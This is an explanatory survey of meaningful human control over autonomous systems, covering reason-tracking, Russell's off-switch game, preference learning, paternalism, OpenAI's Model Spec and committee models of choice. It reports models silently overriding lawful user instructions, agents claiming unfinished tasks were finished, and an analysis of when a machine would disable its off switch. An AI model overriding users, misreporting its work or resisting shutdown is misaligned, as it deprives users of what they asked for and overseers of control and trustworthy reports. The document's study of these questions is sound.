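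A system has to track facts as well as reasons. A weapon must detect whether there are children at its target and change what it does if their presence changes the commander's reasons for attacking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system can be less than perfectly responsive, and that how responsive it must be depends on the setting, so a robot in a hospital should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop.

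Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for it. Nobody satisfies the condition if this understanding is split between people, as when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

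Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it acts. This offers a way out of Wheeler's dilemma about whether a self-driving car should have to consult a human. Designers and legislators can exercise control in advance by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had a lane to itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that an autonomous weapon on a present-day battlefield would not be under such control, partly because it could not distinguish civilians who are fighting from civilians who are not.

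### The reason for the trip

People usually have several reasons for a single action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give the example of a car that steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway to get home, so that she can go to bed early and do her job well the next day. They arrange such reasons on a scale from immediate ("proximal") to distant ("distal"). Immediate reasons, such as an intention to brake, are simple and usually close in time to what they explain. Distant reasons include plans, values and laws, and they affect behaviour through more immediate ones.

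They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving in Autopilot mode when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and the driver, who had not touched the controls for a long time despite several warnings, did not brake. The car was highly responsive to his immediate reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But it did not respond to his intention to reach his destination safely.

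Mecacci and Santoni de Sio identify a more specific failure than the crash itself. The driver had not reacted to the car's warnings, which was evidence that he was not ready to take over. A car that tracked his reason for the trip would have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Without this more specific failure, "tracking" would be little more than another word for safety, because wanting to arrive safely is such a general reason that any crash would count as a failure to track it.

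Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that software agents make this problem worse. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a professor who leads a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier booking. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of them. The professor is committed to mentoring her students and would object to this pattern, but she would not see it in any single refusal.

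She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every message, but she might discover the harm too late if she reviewed only general patterns. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect what it did and revise the agenda. For example, she might not think to mention mentoring until she noticed how many students the agent had turned away.

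The agenda can't just be a list of rules, because new facts can defeat a reason. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be one of the professor's long-standing collaborators.

### Testing for tracking

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translate tracking and tracing into four properties for designers to aim at. They illustrate these properties with self-driving cars and software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews.

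- **Moral limits.** The designers state the situations in which the system ought to operate, as well as those in which it can, and the system stays within them.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the machine have matching pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A car becomes dangerous if its driver believes it is in control when it has left control to the driver.
- **Ability and authority.** Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who merely signs off the software's recommendations has the authority to reject them but may have lost the ability to judge them.
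- **Links to human decisions.** Investigators can connect what the system does to decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them.

These properties are more useful for designing a system than for measuring one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say there is no yes-or-no check for whether a system stays within its moral limits, partly because people disagree about where those limits are.

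Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked for tracking in drivers' own accounts. They used interviews with 103 people who were testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, of which 99 were suitable for analysis. A program searched the transcripts for places where a word about driving, such as "brake", appeared within 20 words of one about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it. These are the totals for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and staying in lane:

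| Driver's perception | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In every case where drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted, but they also felt safe in 13 cases where it had failed. One driver reported sometimes braking by hand because the car slowed down too late for stop signs, but never feeling unsafe. Feeling safe is therefore not good evidence that a car tracks its driver's reasons.

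The association in the table is probably stronger than it would be with independent measurements. The researchers often inferred both what the car did and how the driver felt from the same remark, and a frightened driver is likely to describe the car's behaviour as wrong. The study also considered only drivers' immediate reasons, leaving out their reasons for the trip and the reasons of everyone else on the road.

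Another problem is that "tracked" means that the car met the driver's expectations. One driver described the car moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues use this as an example of the car failing to track reasons. But the driver presumably wanted the faster lane, and the car found it. The car failed to match the driver's judgement about which lane was faster.

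Suryana's (2026) Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, added experiments in a driving simulator. Behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking in particular interactions but could not establish tracing, which depends on what people understand about the system and their own role. A separate analysis of the Tesla interviews examined tracing through whether drivers said they stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility. These answers are relevant, but drivers may not behave as they say they do.

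Suryana also suggests that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they still see the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, tracking and tracing may conflict. A car that responds very well to its driver's reasons will give the driver less cause to worry, and someone other than the driver may then have to satisfy the tracing condition.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but deliberately leave open whose. The reasons may be a driver's, a designer's or a legislature's. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the traffic laws even if its driver interprets them idiosyncratically. Deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgement, so people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it.

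Such disagreements can arise over the hiring software, where an employer may want to attract more applicants and reduce discrimination, while applicants may care more about controlling how they present themselves. Suryana's dissertation develops a method for scoring a car's possible paths against several people's reasons at once, with a separate function for the balance between them. Making the trade-off explicit is an improvement, but someone still has to decide what balance is good.

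Baum and colleagues accept that reasonable people would write different agendas for the same agent. They therefore want the people the agent affects to be able to challenge what it does. They point out that this requires recognised standing to complain and the resources to do so, as well as a readable record. In the professor example, the students' interests enter the agenda because mentoring them is part of her job. People she has no such duty towards would have to rely on the law, her institution's rules or a successful complaint.

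### Motivating or normative reasons

The kind of reason a system tracks also matters. Veluwenkamp points out that writers on meaningful human control often equate reasons with intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. His example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it, and a system that tracks her motivating reason will reproduce her mistake.

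Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's account does. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason whenever she takes the drug, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. But she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons to stop, so responding to motivating reasons isn't enough for control.

The two readings give different results for a case in which a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who present the case, hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails, since it can't respond to the reasons against attacking civilians. The motivating reading is enough to explain why the commander is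 to blame. But it would be a poor test of whether to let the weapon operate unsupervised, and Veluwenkamp's reading is better for that.

His reading has a drawback, however. Suppose Alida's household robot knows the forecast and refuses to hand her the umbrella. It is responding to her normative reasons but no longer doing what she wants. If the stakes were higher, a machine like this could be right about her reasons and still be outside her control. This danger partly motivates designs in which a machine learns people's preferences while remaining uncertain about them.

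Veluwenkamp raises another difficulty, about responsibility. Some reasons are agent-relative: they apply to a particular person because of who she is. For example, I have a reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. Other reasons are agent-neutral and apply to everyone. If the reason for the visit is that it would make somebody happy, anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the reasons that a car tracks belong to its designer as much as to its driver, and identifying them can't show who is responsible for a crash.

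Veluwenkamp considers three responses open to defenders of meaningful human control. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which he thinks is the most plausible option.

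Baum and colleagues choose a version of the first option. They argue that the reasons in an agenda apply to the professor because of her roles. The duty to keep a manuscript confidential might ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares, but it enters her agenda because her institution has a rule about confidentiality. They acknowledge that this limits their account to cases in which someone occupies such a role. Even in those cases, the role seems to explain most of the person's responsibility. If the agent leaks the manuscript, the professor has to answer for it because protecting the manuscript was her job, and she would have to even if the agent had tracked nobody's reasons. The reply is therefore close to Veluwenkamp's preferred option, in which something other than tracking determines who is responsible.

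### Autonomy or controllability

These accounts all keep the usual definition of autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to combine high levels of autonomy with human control, which would make little sense if autonomy already included responsiveness to human reasons. Baum and colleagues treat autonomy as the benefit that constant supervision would destroy. Both accounts add a condition on when independence is acceptable.

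Tracking also does not require a machine to recognise reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to the way mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. A car in a separate lane avoids cyclists without detecting them, because the people who built the lane had already responded to the reason for avoiding them. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a mechanism that responds to reasons helps to make its owner a responsible agent. People are still the responsible agents when the mechanism includes a machine, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly reserve responsibility for humans. So tracking is better understood as part of an account of controllability than as a definition of a machine's autonomy.

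Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. They recommend matching a system's authority to the risk of its task, with full autonomy for routine work, mandatory human supervision for moderate risks and only a supporting role for AI when the risk is high. This approach is simpler than asking whether a system tracks anyone's reasons, but it could miss the harm done by the professor's agent, because declining a meeting is routine work.

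Controllability is also harder to separate from the machine's own ability to respond to reasons in agents like hers. Designers can't build a separate lane for every email, so Baum and colleagues want the agent itself to respond to the considerations in the agenda, with outside limits on what it can do in case it fails. They cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled ready-made ethical cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from a mass of irrelevant ones. An agent reading somebody's correspondence has to pick out those details itself. They also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, which would mislead anyone using those reports to revise an agenda. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using high-risk agents if developers can't yet meet the requirements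 for overseeing them.

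## Autonomy in the service of human interests

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes to measure a machine's rationality by people's objectives instead of its own. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a designer gives a machine an objective, and the machine is rational if it pursues that objective well. Russell and Norvig's textbook once used this model. Wright and Sparks explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023) that the textbook's fourth edition (2021) follows Russell's newer view and describes machines that pursue human objectives but are "necessarily uncertain as to what they are".

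Russell calls the trouble with the standard model the King Midas problem, after the king who was ruined by getting exactly what he asked for. A machine with an incomplete objective would sacrifice whatever its designers forgot to mention and have a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell puts it, the machine needs no survival instinct to have this reason.

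A machine built Russell's way could still work for days without supervision. It would choose its own means and decide when to ask for help, but its ultimate aim would be to give people what they want. Luck and d'Inverno could call it autonomous, with helpfulness as its built-in motivation instead of their factory robot's drive to maintain its power levels. The tracking condition requires only that a machine's behaviour vary with people's reasons, whereas Russell wants to give the machine an incentive to find out what people want.

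### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model of this relationship. It has two players, a human and a machine, who both receive the human's utility as their payoff. The human has a utility function but can't write it down. The machine starts with a probability distribution over what that function might be, and learns more by observing what she does.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) analysed a very simple case in which a machine moves first and has three choices. It can take an action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

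Russell illustrates the game with Alice and her software assistant, Rob, which is considering booking her an expensive hotel. Rob doesn't know how she feels about the price. As far as it can tell, the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The average is 10, so booking at once is worth 10, and switching off is worth 0. If Rob asks and Alice knows the value, she will approve whenever it is above zero. There is a 60% chance of this, and the average value in those cases is 30. If she refuses, the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth

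0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Rob does better by asking because Alice will prevent the bookings she would have regretted. These make up 40% of the possibilities and have an average value of −20, so avoiding them gains 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the advantage of asking over the better of the two alternatives. If *U* is the value of the action to a human who always answers correctly, the advantage is

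Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is the gain from asking rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from asking rather than acting at once. For the hotel, these are 18 and 8. Neither term can be negative, so asking is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good, though the advantage is then smaller.

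The result depends on Rob treating Alice's answer as evidence about what she wants. If Rob instead regarded her as a random obstacle, like lightning, that would stop 40% of its actions regardless of their value, waiting for her would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work on the "shutdown problem", in which researchers tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

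### A mistaken human or a certain machine

The table shows what happens in the hotel example if Alice gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes, and Rob is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10.

| Rob's belief about the value | Alice's answers | Book at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | Always right | 10 | 18 |
| Between −40 and 60 | Wrong 20% of the time | 10 | 12.8 |
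| Between −40 and 60 | Wrong 40% of the time | 10 | 7.6 |
| Exactly 10 | Always right | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly 10 | Wrong 20% of the time | 10 | 8 |

When Alice's error rate is *e*, asking is worth 18 − 26*e*. Rob should stop asking once it expects her to be wrong more than about 31% of the time.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of approval rises smoothly with the value of the action:

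P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

A larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, Alice approves a booking worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth 30 about 95% of the time. Asking her is still worth about 16.5, because most of her mistakes are about bookings that hardly matter. But some people are too unreliable to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

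Certainty is a more serious problem, because a machine that learns from people's behaviour is supposed to become more certain. Once Rob has narrowed the value of the booking to between 5 and 15, asking is worth no more than booking, and any chance that Alice will refuse by mistake makes asking worth less. If Rob has become certain of something false, it has the same incentive to resist correction as a machine with a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that Alice may know facts that Rob doesn't, even if Rob knows exactly what she wants. For instance, she may have heard that the hotel has flooded. But this gives Rob a reason to consult her only if it realises its information may be incomplete.

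The game also leaves out the time people lose when they are interrupted. Asking about the hotel gains 8 points, so Rob should book without asking if the question would waste more than 8 points' worth of Alice's time. Such an assistant would settle routine matters alone and consult her about doubtful ones, so its independence would depend on how well it knew her.

### The reasons behind preferences

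Russell treats people's objectives as preferences in the economist's sense. As Sparks and Wright explain in *Human-centered AI* (2023), this means that a person has a consistent and roughly stable ranking of all the future lives she might lead. If she prefers life A to life B, and B to C, she must prefer A to C.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a machine that learns only the preferences will lack the information it needs to apply them to new cases. Suppose a booking assistant has a record of a traveller always choosing a window seat. The record doesn't show whether he likes the view or likes to sleep against the wall. On a night flight, he has less reason than usual to want a window seat if he likes the view, but more if he likes to sleep against the wall.

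Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. "Thick" concepts, such as health, humour and beauty, both describe and evaluate something. In their model of human decisions, a person first evaluates her options by several thick concepts, weighs the results against one another as far as she can, and then decides. For example, Alice might judge a hotel by its comfort, price and distance from a friend she wants to visit.

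The weighing may be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If Alice's values didn't settle how two options compare, there would be no correct figure for Rob to estimate, and Rob could only set out the considerations and let her choose.

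Defenders of utility functions can reply that a function covering whole lives could include anything that matters to a person, such as promises she made years ago. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility functions are more flexible than simple rewards for each action, but point out that this makes them harder to learn. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more than oranges. But her behaviour fits equally well with a function that gives a utility of 1 to precisely that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else, or with the theory that she consistently does the opposite of what she prefers.

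A machine therefore has to make an assumption about how people think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought.

So far, the criticism improves the assistance game more than it refutes it. Rob could be uncertain about Alice's reasons as well as her rankings, and could ask about both. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to change what a machine aims at. Because a person's preferences vary over time and between situations, and different people's preferences conflict, they conclude that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant. A good human assistant, for example, helps with most of what an employer wants but won't forge a signature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also conclude that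 the people with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards.

### Asking which ends are good

Wright and Sparks raise a more basic objection to Russell's proposal. A machine that served human preferences perfectly would still pursue pointless ends if people had them, and Wright and Sparks would not call such a machine intelligent. They consider the proposal a helpful step away from the idea that intelligence is only finding efficient means, but they want machines to respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, and so to judge for themselves which ends are good. They do not claim that this would make a machine autonomous in Kant's sense, which they think may never be possible.

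They also argue that uncertainty plays an ad hoc role in Russell's account, and that he leaves it unclear what kind of uncertainty a machine needs. They say that if the machine's task were to reflect on normative reasons, this would explain both why it needs uncertainty and what kind. Presumably this is because it is hard to work out what is worth pursuing, so any machine that seriously considered the question would be uncertain about the answer.

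"Ad hoc" seems too harsh. People can't write down everything they want, so Russell's machine would be uncertain even if uncertainty didn't help with the off switch. But Wright and Sparks have identified a real difference. Russell's machine is uncertain about a psychological fact, which enough observation might settle. A machine uncertain about what is good for Alice could remain so even if it knew all her preferences.

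This does not guarantee that the machine would defer to her. In the assistance game, asking the human helps only if her answers are good evidence of the value in question. Alice probably knows what she prefers better than she knows what is good for her. If Rob cared about what was good for her, it might expect her to make more mistakes and so stop consulting her sooner. Normative uncertainty leads a machine to seek guidance, but the machine needs a further reason to seek it from the person it serves.

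Sparks and Wright develop their alternative in *Human-centered AI*, where they compare the economic model of human agency with one inspired by Aristotle. On the economic model, people are rational if their preferences are coherent and they take the means to their ends, however bad those ends are. On the Aristotelian model, people must also have good ends. Aristotle wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Sparks and Wright take him to mean that the doctor works out what healing consists in, and that healing is already a good end. An orator who wins over an audience with lies has not achieved what a good orator aims at. Reasoning well also requires good character, because a callous person may not notice that someone is grieving and needs comfort.

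Four imaginary people show how an assistant might apply the two models. Ebenezer is obsessed with money and neglects his relationships, but his preferences are consistent. An economic assistant would check that he was not deluded about what he wanted and then help him get richer. An Aristotelian assistant would take his true objective to be wealth, meaning the right amount of money, handled in the right way and compatible with the rest of a good life.

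Sherlock is addicted to a drug. He thinks he should stop and is able to, but he keeps using it. The economic assistant has to decide what he really prefers, and it might conclude that he prefers the drug and help him come to terms with that. The Aristotelian assistant would treat his judgement as his objective and his drug use as weakness of will. An economist could say that Sherlock has conflicting aims, a preference for the drug and a second-order preference not to have that preference. Sparks and Wright reply that the economic model gives no reason to favour the second-order preference. The assistant could make Sherlock just as consistent by removing his wish to quit.

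Carnegie gives generously to charity because he believes he should, but it pains him to part with the money. An assistant based on the economic model would offer him little help with this, whereas an Aristotelian one might help him learn to enjoy giving. Emma gives to a person in need one day and ignores a similar person the next, without thinking about why. Both assistants would encourage her to reflect, the economic one to help her discover what she wants and the Aristotelian one to teach her what is worth wanting.

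Sherlock's case is the most persuasive. An assistant can support his decision to quit without any theory of the good life, because he has already made the judgement. The assistant must trust its own judgement over Ebenezer's to correct him. Carnegie is already doing the right thing, and he might reasonably resent an assistant that tried to improve his feelings about it.

### Paternalism

Sparks and Wright take seriously the objection that an assistant is paternalistic if it interferes with people's choices for their own good. They consider the reply that interference might be acceptable if the machine knew best, since Ebenezer and Sherlock might be grateful afterwards. They prefer the reply that people have special access to knowledge about human good. They argue that only someone with courage can know exactly what to do in the face of fear. A machine trying to learn about virtue could therefore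 never ignore what people do and believe.

Sparks and Wright admit that this answers the worry about losing control of the machine better than the worry about paternalism. Even if Ebenezer is wrong about what is good for him, he may have a right to decide, and consent that he would have given if he were wiser is not consent. People also disagree about what makes a life good. The philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people always will, and that they should not impose their own views on one another. An assistant with an Aristotelian theory of the good life might impose that theory on a great many people at once.

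The obvious defence is that a machine needs some idea of what is good to avoid helping people do harm. Russell agrees that machines should not be so loyal that they help their owners harm others. But Sparks and Wright concede that a thinner theory may be enough for this, since a machine could follow John Stuart Mill and defer to people's decisions except when these would harm others. They add that a thin Aristotelian theory might differ little from Mill's. This is a large concession, because a machine with the thinner theory could refuse to help with a fraud without having any authority over how Ebenezer spends his life.

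Replacing interests with preferences does not remove the problem. An economic assistant that expected Alice to answer wrongly 40% of the time would book the hotel without asking, to satisfy her own preferences. The assistance game gives no separate weight to her right to decide. A designer could add that weight by assigning some value to the choice being hers. With an error rate of 40%, a value of more than 2.4 points would make asking the better option again. But someone who believes in a right to decide would say that Alice has it whether or not she values it.

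Responding to normative reasons need not lead to paternalism either, because an agent has a reason not to take a decision that belongs to somebody else. Judging a person's interests is also different from acting on that judgement against her wishes. If a traveller prone to blood clots asks for a window seat, his assistant can mention that an aisle seat would make it easier to walk around, and then book the window seat. The assistant responds to his interest by telling him something he may not have considered, but leaves the choice to him. A robot that refuses to hand Alida her umbrella overrides her choice, even if its forecast is correct.

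Current models sometimes replace their users' judgement with their own without telling them. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models the same 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered what the user had asked for without flagging the change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 42.8% of the instructions and its Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged Claude on 65 of the overrides, it admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

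Some of these overrides may not have been paternalistic. A model that softens a personnel policy may be protecting the employees rather than the manager who asked for the policy. The figures also don't measure whether the changes were improvements. But even a good change does harm if the user doesn't know about it, since a company could send out payment terms it never agreed to. The models could have avoided this by writing what the user requested and listing any suggestions separately, which AlShikh counts as acceptable.

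### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the revision of October 29, 2026, OpenAI tried to find a position between obeying people's words and deciding what is good for them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, explains that as models become more capable, they need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. The revision groups the guidance under five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company describes faithfulness as understanding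 people and helping them pursue what matters to them.

Instructions still have a central place, and a "chain of command" ranks them, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains this ranking by saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. This concern is close to Rawls's, although OpenAI still has to settle some moral questions when it decides what its models must refuse to do.

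Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the new text of the spec at length. The new text warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think again. If a user wants to send an angry email that he may regret, the model can point this out and help him reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of his eventual decision as a decision he has already made.

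日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) gives another example that resembles Sherlock's case. A user has asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later tells it to order a lava cake. Ordering immediately would ignore her earlier request, but refusing outright would give it too much weight. An Aristotelian assistant would side with her considered judgement, and a purely obedient one with her latest instruction. OpenAI wants the model to let her settle the conflict herself by asking whether she intends an exception or would like to wait before deciding.

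Asking works well here because it takes little effort and the user is available to answer. The guidance is less helpful if she says yes every night and then complains every morning. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the whole revision, arguing that several principles already support the answers to many of its new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI handles the off switch differently from Russell. A machine in the assistance game accepts correction because it expects that to serve the human better, so it may stop once it is sure it knows best. The revised Spec requires models to cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct or shut them down, and no instruction from a developer or user can override this. The stated reason is that a model can be wrong even when it is confident. The model may object through legitimate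 channels but may not conceal information or evade monitoring. Because this is a rule, it still applies when the machine is certain, unlike the incentive in the off-switch game. But it works only if training produces models that follow it.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In AlShikh's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol silently overrode 12.4% of the instructions, well below the rates for the two Claude models but about twice the average for the other 13 models.

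## One agent as a committee or a team

The accounts above disagree about whose reasons an agent should respond to, but they all treat the agent as a single decision-maker. The other proposal divides the agent into several decision-makers. Economists and computer scientists can sometimes replace one agent with a group and predict the same choices. This makes the division more precise than the loose metaphor people often use, as when they say that part of them wants another drink. The replacement works for agents whose preferences have gaps, agents that earn several kinds of reward, and agents that forget what they have already done.

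### A committee that must agree

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese pizza, and both toppings to either one alone. It has no preference between pepperoni and mushrooms, and keeps whichever it already has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would be willing to make free swaps in either direction.

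A committee of two makes the same choices if both members must agree to every change. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. If the committee has a mushroom pizza and someone offers pepperoni instead, the mushroom lover vetoes the trade, and the pepperoni lover vetoes the reverse trade. Neither objects to adding the missing topping.

A trader can exploit someone with circular preferences: a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. A trader cannot do this to the committee, because it accepts only trades that leave both members at least as well off, so no series of trades can leave either worse off than at the start. Majority voting would not give the same protection, because majority preferences can also be circular.

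Even so, no single utility function describes the committee. With only four pizzas, we could give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility and add a rule that the agent keeps the pizza it has when utilities are equal. This fails once the menu includes double pepperoni. The committee will swap single pepperoni for double, so double must have a higher utility. But it won't swap mushroom for either of them, or either of them for mushroom, so mushroom would need the same utility as both.

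Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't form a cycle. The method places the options in a space with one dimension per member, so that the agent prefers B to A only if B is at least as high as A on every dimension. Mathematicians call the smallest number of dimensions that works the order dimension. The pizza example needs two, and an infinite set of options may need infinitely many.

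A "weak" utility function could be used instead. It ranks two options correctly whenever the agent has a preference between them, but it also has to put mushroom above or below pepperoni, as if the agent had a preference that nobody had discovered yet. Modelling the agent as a committee explains both why it keeps what it has and what would change its mind. It will never trade its mushroom pizza for one with extra pepperoni, but it will trade for one with both toppings.

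Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders exchange goods only when nobody involved expects to lose, and they never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. Which traders are rich depends on past events, so the market as a whole may hold different investments at two times when prices are the same. Economists say that such a market has no "representative agent", a single imaginary investor whose utility function would explain its behaviour. The market's choices would look inconsistent to someone who saw only the prices, but they make sense as the choices of many traders whose wealth has changed.

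Human choices also depend on history, and Wentworth suggests that people may behave roughly like committees. He would bet that a complete brain scan would reveal several systems with different aims negotiating with each other, rather than a single system. The mathematics doesn't support this bet, because any consistent preferences can be modelled as a committee's, including preferences that have gaps only because the agent lacks information or time to think. A person's choices can therefore fit a committee without this being evidence that its members exist in the person's brain.

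### Committees and chance

Wentworth left open how his argument would work under uncertainty. Economists had already dealt with the case in which the probabilities are known. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which an agent maximises the expected value of one utility function. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) keeps all of these conditions except completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.

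The options are lotteries, which are probability distributions over a set of prizes *X*. Write *p* ≽ *q* if the agent considers lottery *p* at least as good as lottery *q*. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and if *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, then *p* ≽ *r*. There are two further conditions:

- **Independence.** If *p* ≽ *q*, then mixing both with the same third lottery *r* does not change the ranking. For any λ between 0 and 1, λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* ≽ λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*.
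- **Continuity.** If one sequence of lotteries approaches *p* and another approaches *q*, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then *p* ≽ *q*.

The theorem applies when *X* is a compact metric space, which covers any finite set of prizes and any range of sums of money that includes its end points. It states that preferences satisfy both conditions if and only if there is a closed and convex set *U* of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

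*p* ≽ *q* if and only if E*ₚ*(*u*) ≥ E*_q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*

Here E*ₚ*(*u*) is the expected value of *u* under lottery *p*. One lottery is at least as good as a second exactly when every member of the committee expects to do at least as well from the first. If *U* contains only one function, apart from rescaled copies, this is ordinary expected utility theory.

Suppose each pizza lover assigns a utility of 1 to a pizza with their favourite topping and 0 to a pizza without it. The committee has a coin toss between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to swap it for a 60% chance of a pizza with both toppings and a 40% chance of plain cheese. The swap raises each member's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6, so the committee accepts. If the committee instead had a guaranteed pepperoni pizza, the same offer would lower the pepperoni lover's expected utility from 1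 to 0.6 and raise the mushroom lover's from 0 to 0.6, so the committee would have no preference.

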